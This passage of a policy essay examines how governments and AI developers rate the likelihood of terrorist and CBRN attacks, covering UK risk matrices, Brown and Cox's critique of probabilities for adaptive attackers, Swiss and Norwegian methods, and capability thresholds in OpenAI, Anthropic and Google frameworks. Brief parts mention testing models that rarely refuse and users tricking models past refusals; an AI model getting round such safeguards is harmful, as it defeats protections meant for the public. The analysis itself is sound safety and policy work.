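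An average can also fall when the danger has increased. Four attacks that each score 3 for likelihood have an average of 3. If assessors identify two more possible attacks and score each of them 1, the average drops to 2.3 and the group moves one column to the left, even though there are now six possible attacks rather than four. This could explain the apparent move of larger-scale CBRN attacks in 2026, but so could a real fall in likelihood. In 2025 the UK government lowered the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure, another averaged group, from 4 to 3 without publishing a reason, and either explanation could apply there too.

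The government argues that publishing individual ratings might help an attacker, and that the people who most need the detail can get it. Officials and local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services and councils that plan for disasters, use the classified assessment, but companies, researchers and most members of Parliament cannot see it. As a compromise, the government could publish the chance that at least one attack in the group happens, which would be more useful than the average and would not reveal which weapon is most likely.

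### Unlike risks in the same cell

Even with a common period and no secrecy, a matrix would be a poor guide to spending. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that sorting risks into cells discards so much information that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

In the British matrix, this problem is worst in the top row. An attack with a 1% chance of killing 1,001 people belongs in the same cell, for catastrophic risks at 1–5%, as one with a 5% chance of killing 840,000, roughly the toll of the 2023 pandemic scenario. Multiplying chance by deaths gives about 10 expected deaths for the first attack and 42,000 for the second, or about 4,200 times as many.

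Cells can also put risks in the wrong order. A 4% chance of 1,100 deaths comes to 44 expected deaths, while a 0.9% chance of 840,000 deaths comes to 7,560. Both are rated catastrophic, but the risk with fewer expected deaths is one likelihood column further to the right, so it looks like the higher priority.

Cox found that matrices perform worst when likelihood falls as severity rises. He argued that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. CBRN attacks fit this pattern. The register rates larger attacks as less likely than smaller ones, which is to be expected because killing more people usually takes more skill and material.

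Spending decisions also depend on how much a precaution would achieve for its price, which neither axis measures. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness to the Lords committee on extreme risks asked whether a risk in the top right-hand corner was really a risk if it was very easy to mitigate. Suppose £10 million of screening at DNA synthesis companies would halve the chance of a biological attack, whereas halving the chance of a power outage would cost £2 billion. The screening might be the better purchase even if the outage were the worse risk.

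A defender of the matrix can reply that nobody should allocate money by reading off its cells. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. A chart with more than 70 entries on one page helps a newcomer see roughly which risks the country faces. On this view, the matrix works like a table of contents, and people making serious decisions use the underlying percentages and estimates of harm.

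Giving that reply means accepting most of Cox's point, but the case for rating attacks and accidents together still holds. Comparing an attack with an accident requires a probability for each over the same period and an estimate of the harm from each, but it doesn't require sorting them into cells. A plain list with a range for each number would allow better comparisons than the matrix does. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can give an attack a meaningful probability, because attackers respond to what defenders do.

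### What reviewers asked for and what changed

Three outside reviews of the British system were carried out or published after Covid-19 arrived. They focused mainly on pandemics, but several of their criticisms also apply to attacks.

#### The Lords committee on extreme risks

In 2021, the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which concluded that the pandemic had exposed the country's risk management as "deficient and too inflexible", as Research Professional News reported. The committee wanted the UK to prepare better for scenarios it had never experienced, which would include a large biological attack.

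In a January 2023 debate, the committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, reminded the House of Lords that the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had told the committee that other governments regarded the British assessment as a gold standard. By then, Covid-19 had caused about 211,000 deaths, compared with the assessment's upper figure of 100. Lord Rees complained in the same debate of too much secrecy and too little input from outside experts.

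The minister replied in the House of Lords that the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations in whole or in part. The minister also promised a more detailed register and said that the new classified assessment had involved a great deal of external challenge.

The government provided the extra detail it had promised. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* counted 38 risks on the 2020 matrix, whereas the 2023 edition described 89. The government also extended the assessment period for floods and industrial accidents, but not for the engineered pandemics and cyber attacks that had prompted Lord Rees's complaint.

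The government did less about who is in charge of managing risks. In later evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, a witness noted that the government had still not appointed the chief risk officer the committee had called for. The witness wanted someone outside the responsible department to oversee its work on a serious risk such as a novel pathogen, and independent experts to scrutinise both. This matters for likelihood scores because the department that estimates a risk is also responsible for managing it. If it gave a high score to a risk it had done little about, it would have to explain its inaction.

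#### The Royal Academy of Engineering

The Royal Academy of Engineering challenged the method during the UK government's two-year review. The government called the review the most substantial since the assessment began and said that both the Academy and the Lords inquiry had informed it.

The main changes were the longer period for accidents, new measures of impact and the removal of chronic risks from the register. The government kept what it called the fundamentals. Assessors still merge intent, capability and vulnerability into a single percentage, and each risk still gets one likelihood grade on the matrix. The review therefore improved the assessment of harm more than the assessment of how likely attacks are.

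#### The Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised reliance on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and recommended that assessors consider a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

The UK government responded in January 2025. In that year's register, it gave the use of "multiple and varied scenarios" as an example of how it was strengthening its method. It had also begun to update individual risks whenever new evidence appeared, instead of waiting for periodic reviews. This helps with attacks because a two-year estimate can go out of date quickly.

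The public matrix has changed less. The 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and only eight linked scenarios, so most risks still have one position. For CBRN attacks, extra scenarios might make the published rating harder to interpret, because the government would average them into the existing groups. An assessor could add a slow-spreading engineered virus and a fast-spreading one, in line with the Inquiry's advice, and the published rating would shift only slightly, if at all.

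The newest criticism came from the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which wrote in November 2026 that most resilience plans were out of date because they dealt with one crisis at a time, such as a power outage or a cyber attack, rather than several at once. Accidents sometimes coincide by chance, and one can set off another. But an attacker can also choose to strike when hospitals are already full, so multiplying the separate likelihoods of an attack and a winter flu wave would understate the chance of facing both.

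## The case against giving attackers a probability

British assessors give a nerve agent attack a percentage so that officials can compare it with a flood. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that such a percentage can lead a government to defend the wrong places. Cox also wrote the 2008 critique of risk matrices. Engineers first used probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactor accidents, and DHS later applied it to terrorism. Brown and Cox reject the version in which analysts multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would then do.

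Attackers act on what they know at the time of the attack, which may include the defender's plans and information the defender lacked when estimating the probability. A reactor valve, by contrast, fails at the same rate whatever engineers estimate.

### When guards move the attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist group will attack either a railway station, where it would kill 1,000 people, or a concert hall, where it would kill 900. Assessors estimate an 80% chance that it will choose the station. The government can guard one place heavily, which would cut deaths there by 90%, or guard both lightly, which would cut deaths at either by 60%.

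| Defence | Expected deaths if the 80% stays fixed | Deaths if the group picks the deadlier target after seeing the guards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 1,000 |
| Station guarded heavily | 260 | 900 |
| Hall guarded heavily | 818 | 1,000 |
| Both guarded lightly | 392 | 400 |

Guarding the station is clearly the best choice if the probability is fixed, but the group can see the guards, so it attacks the hall and kills 900 people. The government expected to save 720 lives but saved only 100. Lightly guarding both places would have saved 600. The 80% may have been a good estimate when the assessors made it, but it became wrong because the government acted on it.

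In the example, the group loses nothing by switching targets. But a group with a grudge against the railway, or one that has spent a year studying the station, might attack it anyway, and the fixed estimate would then be a reasonable guide.

Brown and Cox also describe attackers who read the risk assessment. One looks at a ranking of five possible attacks, avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and chooses the middle one. The attacks that the experts ranked as most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure what would work, copies whichever attack the experts ranked as most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking come true, as it would even if a random number generator had produced it.

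### What secrecy does not solve

Brown and Cox's main example does not depend on the attacker seeing the defender's rankings, which a government can keep secret. In the example, an attacker has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. The attacker cares only about success, and these defences limit the harm without making success less likely, so the defender's decision does not affect which plan the attacker chooses.

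If the attacker can find out beforehand whether Plan B would work, defending lightly against both plans saves more lives than defending heavily against B, even though B looks like the obvious one to defend against. There is a 60% chance that B would work. If it wouldn't, the attacker turns to Plan A, which still has a 30% chance. Defending heavily against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending lightly against both saves 576,000.

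The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker is able to test. Brown and Cox give the attack probabilities for three cases, and the expected deaths follow from their other numbers:

| What the attacker can test | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths with B defended heavily | Expected deaths with both defended lightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
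| Plan B only | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the bottom row, the attacker uses A if both plans would work and gives up if neither would, which happens 28% of the time. Better information can therefore deter an attacker, but it also makes a bet on plan B much more dangerous for the defender.

A defender who does not know which row applies has no single correct probability for either attack. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. Here that means defending lightly against both plans, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000. They also recommend that governments put less effort into guessing where attackers will strike and more into resilience, such as power grids that keep working or recover quickly whatever damages them.

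A long record of attacks does not remove the problem. In another of their invented examples, the attackers know that some of them are much more skilled than others, and the defender does not:

| Attackers | Successful type A attacks | Successful type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

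The defender sees only the bottom row and so guards against type A. Yet both groups succeed more often with type B, which looks weak only because the elite rarely use it. If every attacker switched to type B and each group kept its current success rate with it, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to about 49%. The record of biological attacks is far shorter, but it can mislead in the same way. If the most capable terrorists have so far preferred bombs, it will understate what they could do with a pathogen.

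### Plausibility grades in Switzerland

The Swiss government cites Brown and Cox in its national risk analysis. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) gives accidents and natural hazards a frequency, such as once in 300 years, but grades attacks by plausibility. The office says it cannot reliably say how often attacks will happen, because there are too few cases for statistics, the threat changes quickly, and attackers are unpredictable and respond to changes in security.

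Experts base the grade on four indicators. Two concern intent and ability. The first is what intelligence agencies know about people who might want to carry out the attack, which the Federal Intelligence Service alone scores for most scenarios. The second is whether anyone has carried out or attempted something similar. The other two concern feasibility, with one covering equipment and technical knowledge and the other covering people, money and organisation. Each pair produces a score from 1 to 5, and the average of the two scores, in half-point steps, places the attack in one of five classes from "hardly plausible" to "highly plausible".

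An attack that would be easy but that nobody seems to want could score 1 for intent and 5 for feasibility. An attack that a known group wants but would find very hard could score 5 for intent and 1 for feasibility. Both average 3, or "quite plausible", but they call for different precautions, and a new tool that made the technical work easier would matter far more for the second. Readers therefore need the separate scores as well as the average.

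The office plots attacks and other hazards on separate matrices. Both measure damage in Swiss francs, so a reader can compare the damage from a chemical attack with that from an earthquake. However, the office warns that nobody can compare the plausibility of the attack with the frequency of the earthquake. This is in tension with its aims, because it also says that comparing hazards is essential for using limited resources efficiently.

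### Norway's three factors

Some Norwegian security specialists leave out likelihood. A national standard from 2014, NS 5832, defines security risk as the relationship between a threat to a valuable asset and the asset's vulnerability to that threat. Assessors therefore rate value, threat and vulnerability, instead of the likelihood and consequence used in an older standard, NS 5814. The Norwegian Defence Estates Agency, which assesses security at military and other important sites, was using both approaches and asked the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment to compare them.

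For *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger* ("Approaches to risk assessment for deliberate unwanted acts"), Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues (2015) reviewed standards and research and interviewed nine specialists. One of them, Roy Stranden, said the dispute had become almost a religious war, in which many people had taken sides without understanding the difference.

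Supporters of the three factors like the early focus on value. A company that first works out what it most needs to protect may find it has to secure only part of its premises. Joakim Barane, who favours the newer standard, told the researchers that the chance of being attacked was hard for security staff to deal with and partly irrelevant. On this view, assessors should ask whether an attack would succeed if someone tried.

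Busmundrud and colleagues found that the two approaches go through almost the same steps, and that assessors who use the three factors judge likelihood at least three times without calling it that. These assessors consider only threats they can imagine, and so treat the rest as too unlikely to matter. They then drop some combinations of threat and target as unrealistic, and may later drop others because the target turns out not to be vulnerable. The researchers concluded that a likelihood judgement based on the available knowledge is "necessary and inevitable", even for assessors who follow the newer standard.

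Part of the disagreement was over the Norwegian word *sannsynlighet*, which means both "probability" and "likelihood". Members of the group that drafted the newer standard took it to mean a frequency calculated from past cases. Terje Aven, a risk researcher who was defending likelihood as a degree of belief, replied in his interview that hardly anyone who knows the field wants to use such frequencies for attacks, and that security people had built a straw man.

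The comparison does not show how precise that belief can be. Busmundrud and colleagues note that Norway's domestic security service, a main source of such judgements, is uncertain about them. They suggest that assessors could set the chance of an attack at either zero or one and estimate only whether it would succeed. That may be enough for a guard deciding which door to reinforce, but it would be little help to a minister choosing between the door and a flood wall, because every attack not set at zero would count as certain.

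### AI and engineering biology as chronic risks

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) also has no likelihood scores, but for a different reason. It covers 26 long-term problems, including the effects of AI and of engineering biology (designing and altering living things for practical use). The government says the "systemic and enduring nature" of these risks makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. Climate change and plant pests have no likelihood scores either, so the reason cannot be that an opponent might adapt.

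For each risk, officials describe the current position and explore how it might develop, using evidence reviews and workshops about possible futures. They also map which chronic risks could worsen which emergencies. This approach makes sense for AI as a whole, because asking for the chance that "AI" happens in the next five years would be meaningless. But a specific event, such as someone using an AI model to help make and release a pathogen, either happens in a given period or doesn't, so it has a likelihood.

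The government leaves such events to the National Risk Register, which still gives CBRN attacks a percentage likelihood and so remains open to Brown and Cox's objection. When the Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the minister replied that the government treats AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

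### Estimates that governments keep secret

A register may omit a likelihood that analysts have estimated but kept secret. According to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), US analysts took likelihoods for five kinds of CBRN attack from a DHS probabilistic model and classified them as secret. For a nuclear attack, they considered nine cities, four sizes of explosion and 12 times of year. They published some estimates of harm, such as environmental damage, but withheld comparisons of risk because they had calculated risk by multiplying harm by a secret frequency.

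The British register includes war scenarios that it does not place on the matrix. In one, *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, a hostile country attacks infrastructure with missiles and cyber operations. Robert Hall, writing in Professional Security about the 2023 edition, found it understandable that an unclassified document gave no likelihood or impact for such attacks. The UK Government (2023) said it had left out highly sensitive information in a small number of cases, for national security or commercial reasons. The war ratings therefore probably exist but are secret, though the government does not say so. In 2025 the government also removed the matrix from its entry on malicious drones, without giving a reason.

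Officials can use a secret estimate to set budgets, and reviewers with clearance can check it, but neither is possible if assessors declined to make one. Assessors could state in the register whether they withheld an estimate or never made one, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. However, secrecy does not resolve Brown and Cox's objection, because an attacker who never sees the estimate may still see the guards and can still test a plan before using it.

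### What a budget implies

Refusing to estimate likelihood is hardest to defend when a government has to divide money between preventing attacks and reducing other dangers. In the earlier example, guarding the station and the hall lightly would save 600 lives if the attack took place. Suppose the same money would buy a flood wall that saves 20 lives on average over the same period. The guards save more lives on average if the chance of an attack is above 20 in 600, or about 3.3%. An official who wants to save the most lives and pays for the guards is treating the chance as higher than that.

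This reply succeeds, but the purchase implies only that the chance is above 3.3%, and it could be 5% or 50%. Officials might also buy the guards for other reasons, such as public fear of terrorism. Still, the break-even figure makes the judgement easier, because intelligence analysts who could not defend an exact percentage may be able to say whether the chance is above or below 3.3%.

The reply also shows a limit of Brown and Cox's advice, which helps a defender divide a security budget but not decide how large it should be. Their examples start with an attacker who already intends to strike, and the defender can then hedge between targets without knowing which one the attacker will choose. But the right size for the budget depends on whether anyone will attack at all.

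A register that serves only emergency planning loses little by leaving likelihood out.

### Whether plausibility is likelihood in other words

The Swiss grades look very much like likelihoods. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Risk matrix and hazard files* says that the higher a scenario sits in the interactive matrix, the greater the "plausibility of its occurrence". The office's experts consider much the same factors as British assessors, who combine intent, capability and vulnerability into a percentage. The office has also dropped attacks on hazardous goods trains from its analysis because it no longer considers them plausible with current safeguards. This seems to mean that such attacks have become less likely.

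The Swiss grades don't show how much more likely one attack is than another. An attack in class 4 might be twice as likely as one in class 2, or 100 times as likely. Leaving this out is more honest than making up a percentage, but nobody can then multiply the grade by the damage and compare the result with the expected damage from a flood.

Plausibility grades also do not solve the problem for which the office cites Brown and Cox. The attacker who chooses the middle of five attacks needs only a ranking, and the grades provide one. If the Swiss guarded against class 4 attacks and ignored those in class 2, they could push attackers towards class 2, just as a government using percentages could. The better argument for the grades is that precise figures are hard to justify with so little evidence.

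### Modelling what the attacker may learn

Barry Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article on terrorism risk prompted Brown and Cox's paper, held that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, whether they concern attacks, natural hazards or engineered systems. On this view, an analyst who expects the attacker to do research can account for that research in the estimate.

Brown and Cox's own example supports this. Once the defender knows that the attacker can test plan B, ordinary probability gives a 60% chance of attack B and a 40% chance of attack A, which correctly leads the defender to guard against both. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what the attacker might later learn, for instance with decision trees, which map each choice and what might follow from it. They object to analysts who skip this step and simply ask experts how likely each attack is.

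A defender can use probability even when unsure what the attacker can test. Suppose the attacker can test either plan B or nothing. Given the deaths in the earlier table, defending heavily against B is better if the chance that the attacker can test it is below 62.5%, and defending lightly against both plans is better if the chance is higher. Ezell and colleagues are therefore right that an adaptive attacker does not make probability meaningless.

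Brown and Cox wrote in a rejoinder that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" if the terrorists know things the analysts do not. This is a fair warning about practice, because the 62.5% is useful only if the defender has listed the right possibilities. In the example, it leaves out an attacker who can test both plans. Adding that possibility makes the light defence look better, because it raises expected deaths under a heavy defence of B to 342,000.

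The modelling reply therefore refutes the claim that nobody can give attackers a probability, but it does not justify a single percentage that assessors set before anyone has chosen the defences. An estimate for the station should specify the guards there and at the hall. Assessors should redo it when the guards at either place change, or when a new tool makes it easier for attackers to find out whether a plan would work.

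## The case for rating severity and capability without likelihood

Assessors who distrust probability estimates for attacks can instead rate the tools an attacker might use. They assess what harm a tool could make possible and how much of the work of an attack it can already do, and they require safeguards once it reaches a level they set in advance. They don't need to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google manage the risk of biological misuse of their AI models in roughly this way, and researchers have applied the same idea to specialised biological software.

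One reason to leave out likelihood is that capability is easier to observe than intent. A company can test whether its model helps a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure, but it cannot count the beginners who would use that help to kill people. The test result also stays the same when an attacker learns how a target is defended, which avoids part of Brown and Cox's objection to probabilities.

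An estimate of likelihood may also make no difference to the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill a million people and that nobody can say whether its chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A safeguard that halves the chance saves 5,000 lives on average in the first case and 50 in the second. If the safeguard costs £10 million, that is £2,000 or £200,000 per life saved. Most governments would pay either price, so they can decide to buy the safeguard without settling which likelihood is right.

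The remaining reason is that a company cannot calculate the frequency of attacks until enough have occurred, which is too late to prevent them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats experience with earlier models as a good guide to existing risks, but adds that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. A company also cannot recall a model once someone has stolen it.

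### How a capability threshold works

Each company sets its capability thresholds by working back from a harm it wants to prevent to the ability a model would need to contribute to it. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. It associates the lower, High, with more frequent attacks by terrorists using known agents, and the upper, Critical, with a new agent that could kill millions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also separates known weapons from new ones. The harm it describes for new weapons is an event at least as bad as Covid-19. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, covers all CBRN weapons together and separates "significant" harm from "severe" harm, without giving a number of deaths for either.

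| Company and threshold | What the model would make possible | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts develop a highly dangerous new agent, or the model and its equipment do all the work of making an agent | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
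| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Filters, access controls, constant testing for weaknesses, and security measures |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team manages without a world-leading specialist | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| Google, tracked level | Attackers with low to medium resources could cause significant harm | Safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk before release |
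| Google, critical level | The same attackers could cause additional harm on a severe scale | The same, plus a written safety case and stronger security |

All three companies measure uplift against a fixed starting point. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. The fixed starting point matters because progress comes in small steps. If each new model made an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the attacker would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A company that compared each model only with the one before might never find that a model had reached its threshold.

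#### The evidence that triggers a threshold

OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset pass marks. For biology, they cover the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way round refusals, and they give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to use it. If the tests are inconclusive, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. The committee then advises the company's leaders, who decide.

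Google runs similar tests and also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that a model does not pass a critical level unnoticed between assessments. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 because it said they could miss new dangers or trigger precautions too early. It now relies on a reasoned argument from all the evidence. This is more flexible, but outsiders cannot point to a failed test as evidence that Anthropic should have acted.

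#### What the safeguards have to achieve

OpenAI lists several ways to show that malicious users cannot do severe harm with a model. It can show that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only people the company trusts have access. Together, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises as too vague to show how much protection is enough. The threshold defines fairly precisely when OpenAI must act, but the company decides afterwards whether it has done enough.

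The response can also depend on competitors. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Google also takes other companies' models into account. Anthropic publishes strict recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them unilaterally, and it separately lists what it will do alone. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judged it better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

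### Cyber misuse and the first Critical rating

OpenAI's thresholds for cyber attacks follow the same pattern. A model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Google has one critical level for cyber attacks, and Anthropic's policy has none.

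In 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on tests and expert opinion, it could not "rule out" that a new model called Astra had cyber capabilities at the upper threshold, Critical. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated on 1 September that the model met the threshold, the first to do so.

"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard for a developer because it puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe. It suits a danger that could be extreme, since missing the danger could do far more harm than the delay caused by a false alarm. But tests can hardly ever show that a model completely lacks an ability, so as models improve, a company that applied the standard strictly would end up treating every new model as dangerous.

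The Astra case also shows how hard it is to fix the response in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI said it was also strengthening its monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. The threshold worked as a warning, but OpenAI was still designing much of its response as Astra neared it.

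### Where likelihood comes back

All of the companies judge how likely an attack is, though none assigns it a percentage and their wording often does not look like an estimate.

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It calls a danger plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the model to severe harm. Taken literally, this test excludes very little, because an imaginative analyst can connect almost any ability to a disaster. Someone therefore has to discard the far-fetched pathways, which requires judging likelihood. Busmundrud and colleagues found Norwegian security assessors doing the same.

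OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is a good example. A nuclear explosion in a city would easily count as severe harm, yet the company treats nuclear misuse as a research topic and tracks it less closely than biology. One reason is that it cannot fully study the subject without classified information. It also cites the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment, which affects whether anyone could build a bomb but not how much damage it would do.

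The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly advises companies to write cyber misuse scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. The list does not include probability, but the forum wants the scenarios to test safeguards against "plausible" attacks.

Anthropic is more open about considering likelihood. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that using or stealing their models will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It also focuses on the kinds of team that attackers would realistically have. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, partly because it estimated likelihood from a head count. So few employees might be able to steal a model that they barely affected the risk.

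Google defines its critical level for CBRN weapons by "additional expected harm at severe scale". If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%, the additional expected harm is 200 deaths a year. Google does not explain whether "severe" describes the 100,000 deaths or the 200. If it describes the 100,000, almost any uplift towards such an attack would cross the threshold, but if it describes the 200, Google would need to know how much the model raised the probability of an attack to tell whether it had crossed the threshold.

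Google may consider likelihood again when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. If people have rarely tried to misuse comparable models, it may accept weaker safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from timing, because we would expect a short record with few attempts before the first serious attack. OpenAI's warning about harms that have never happened is the better guide for catastrophic misuse, though Google's approach makes sense for common cyber crime, where there are many cases to count.

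The companies have therefore left out only absolute probabilities, not likelihood altogether. This is still an advantage, because a company can estimate how much a model increases the danger without knowing how likely an attack was to begin with. If a trial shows that three times as many beginners complete the hardest step of an attack with a model's help, the danger from beginners has roughly tripled, provided that nothing else stops them. But the company would need to know whether the original chance was one in a thousand or one in a million to judge whether tripling it is an emergency.

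### Scores for biological software

In biology, the problem extends beyond chatbots to AI tools that work directly with biological data, which researchers use, for example, to design proteins. Many groups make these tools, so no single company's policy covers them all. In 2025, the policy research institute RAND Europe and the think tank CLTR published a Global Risk Index of such tools.

The assessors narrowed 1,131 tools to 57 (Zakaria, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, 2026). They rated each of the 57 for abilities useful for misuse, maturity (how well developed the tool is) and availability (how easily people can get it). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that someone should examine them case by case. The other 29 were in neither group.

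Nearly half of the 57 tools were red or amber, but that share can't be generalised to all biological AI tools, because the assessors had selected the 57 as the state of the art. The more useful finding is that the concern is concentrated in a small number of tools. A government could realistically talk to the developers of 13 tools, but it would struggle to supervise more than a thousand.

Two of the three ratings also contain information about likelihood. More people can misuse a tool that anyone can download and run than a prototype that works only in its inventor's laboratory. The index leaves out intent. It is closer to the two feasibility indicators in the Swiss method than to a pure rating of harm.

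RAND's 2026 risk-scoring tool combines a score for severity with a score for the skill an actor would need. Fewer people could attempt a task that requires one of a few hundred specialists than a task a student could manage. The skill score can therefore stand in for part of the likelihood, as long as specialists and students are about equally inclined to attack.

The rule for joining two such scores can decide which danger comes first. In this invented example, assessors grade severity from 1 to 5 and ease from 1, for a task that only leading specialists could do, to 5, for one that almost anybody could do:

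| Misuse | Severity | Ease | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic but very hard | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Limited but easier | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The catastrophic misuse ranks above the limited one when assessors add the scores, but below it when they multiply them. Neither rule is obviously right, because a severity of 4 does not mean twice as many deaths as a severity of 2. Assessors can avoid the arithmetic by deciding in advance which action each pair of scores should trigger, such as an expert review for any misuse with a severity of 5. They would then have to defend each decision openly, which takes more work but makes the decisions easier for others to check.

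Skill scores can also go out of date quickly. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents (language models that can operate other software) could carry out the first steps of using biological tools, and concluded that this could lower the expertise people need. They tested initial interactions rather than a complete design, so the result does not show that a beginner with an agent can replace a specialist. But a tool that seemed safe because it was hard to operate may need a new score when a better agent appears, even if the tool itself has not changed.

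#### The observatory and the unnamed tools

RAND describes existing assessments of biological tools as mostly static, and it is building the Risk Index Observatory to keep the ratings current. The observatory will eventually search the web for new tools automatically. A language model will read their technical descriptions and sort them for experts to review. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools and find suitable safeguards, though it stresses that a good result will not certify a tool as safe.

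RAND will publish only summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users. The original index was similarly cautious and did not name the 57 tools. One complaint is that this makes the ratings hard to use. A university that hosts a red tool cannot tell from the index that it should restrict access, and a developer who thinks a rating is wrong has nothing to dispute. Independent biologists cannot check whether the assessors overlooked a dangerous tool or exaggerated the abilities of a harmless one.

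Leaving the names out avoids giving attackers a public list of the most dangerous tools, which would save them from having to search. *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a later project that builds on the index's scoring method, interprets the omission as deliberate and also leaves the names out. This is reasonable for the red tools, especially those that anyone can download. The argument is weaker for withholding the ratings from developers and outside reviewers, since the assessors could tell each developer its own rating privately and let a few vetted scientists check the whole list.

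### What the missing probability prevents

Rating capability avoids the false precision of giving an unprecedented attack a 3% chance, but omitting likelihood becomes a problem when safeguards are expensive. In the earlier example, a £10 million safeguard was worth buying whether the chance of the attack was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the same protection cost £5 billion, each life saved would cost £1 million at the higher chance and £100 million at the lower one. Many governments would pay £1 million per life but few would pay £100 million, so the decision depends on the likelihood, which nobody has estimated.

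Some of the companies' safeguards also hinder beneficial uses. Halting a model's development, as OpenAI's framework prescribes for some Critical abilities, delays everything useful the model might have done. Even a filter on biology questions will sometimes block people who are working on vaccines.

The companies acknowledge that they have to weigh such downsides. Anthropic promises to explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Google recommends only moderate security for models that cross its cyber threshold, although it thinks well-resourced states might want to steal them. It argues that automated defences could limit the damage and that stricter security would probably slow innovation too much. Both companies are comparing a benefit with a risk whose size depends on how likely an attack is. Unless they state that likelihood, a reader cannot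 tell which assumption their conclusions rest on.

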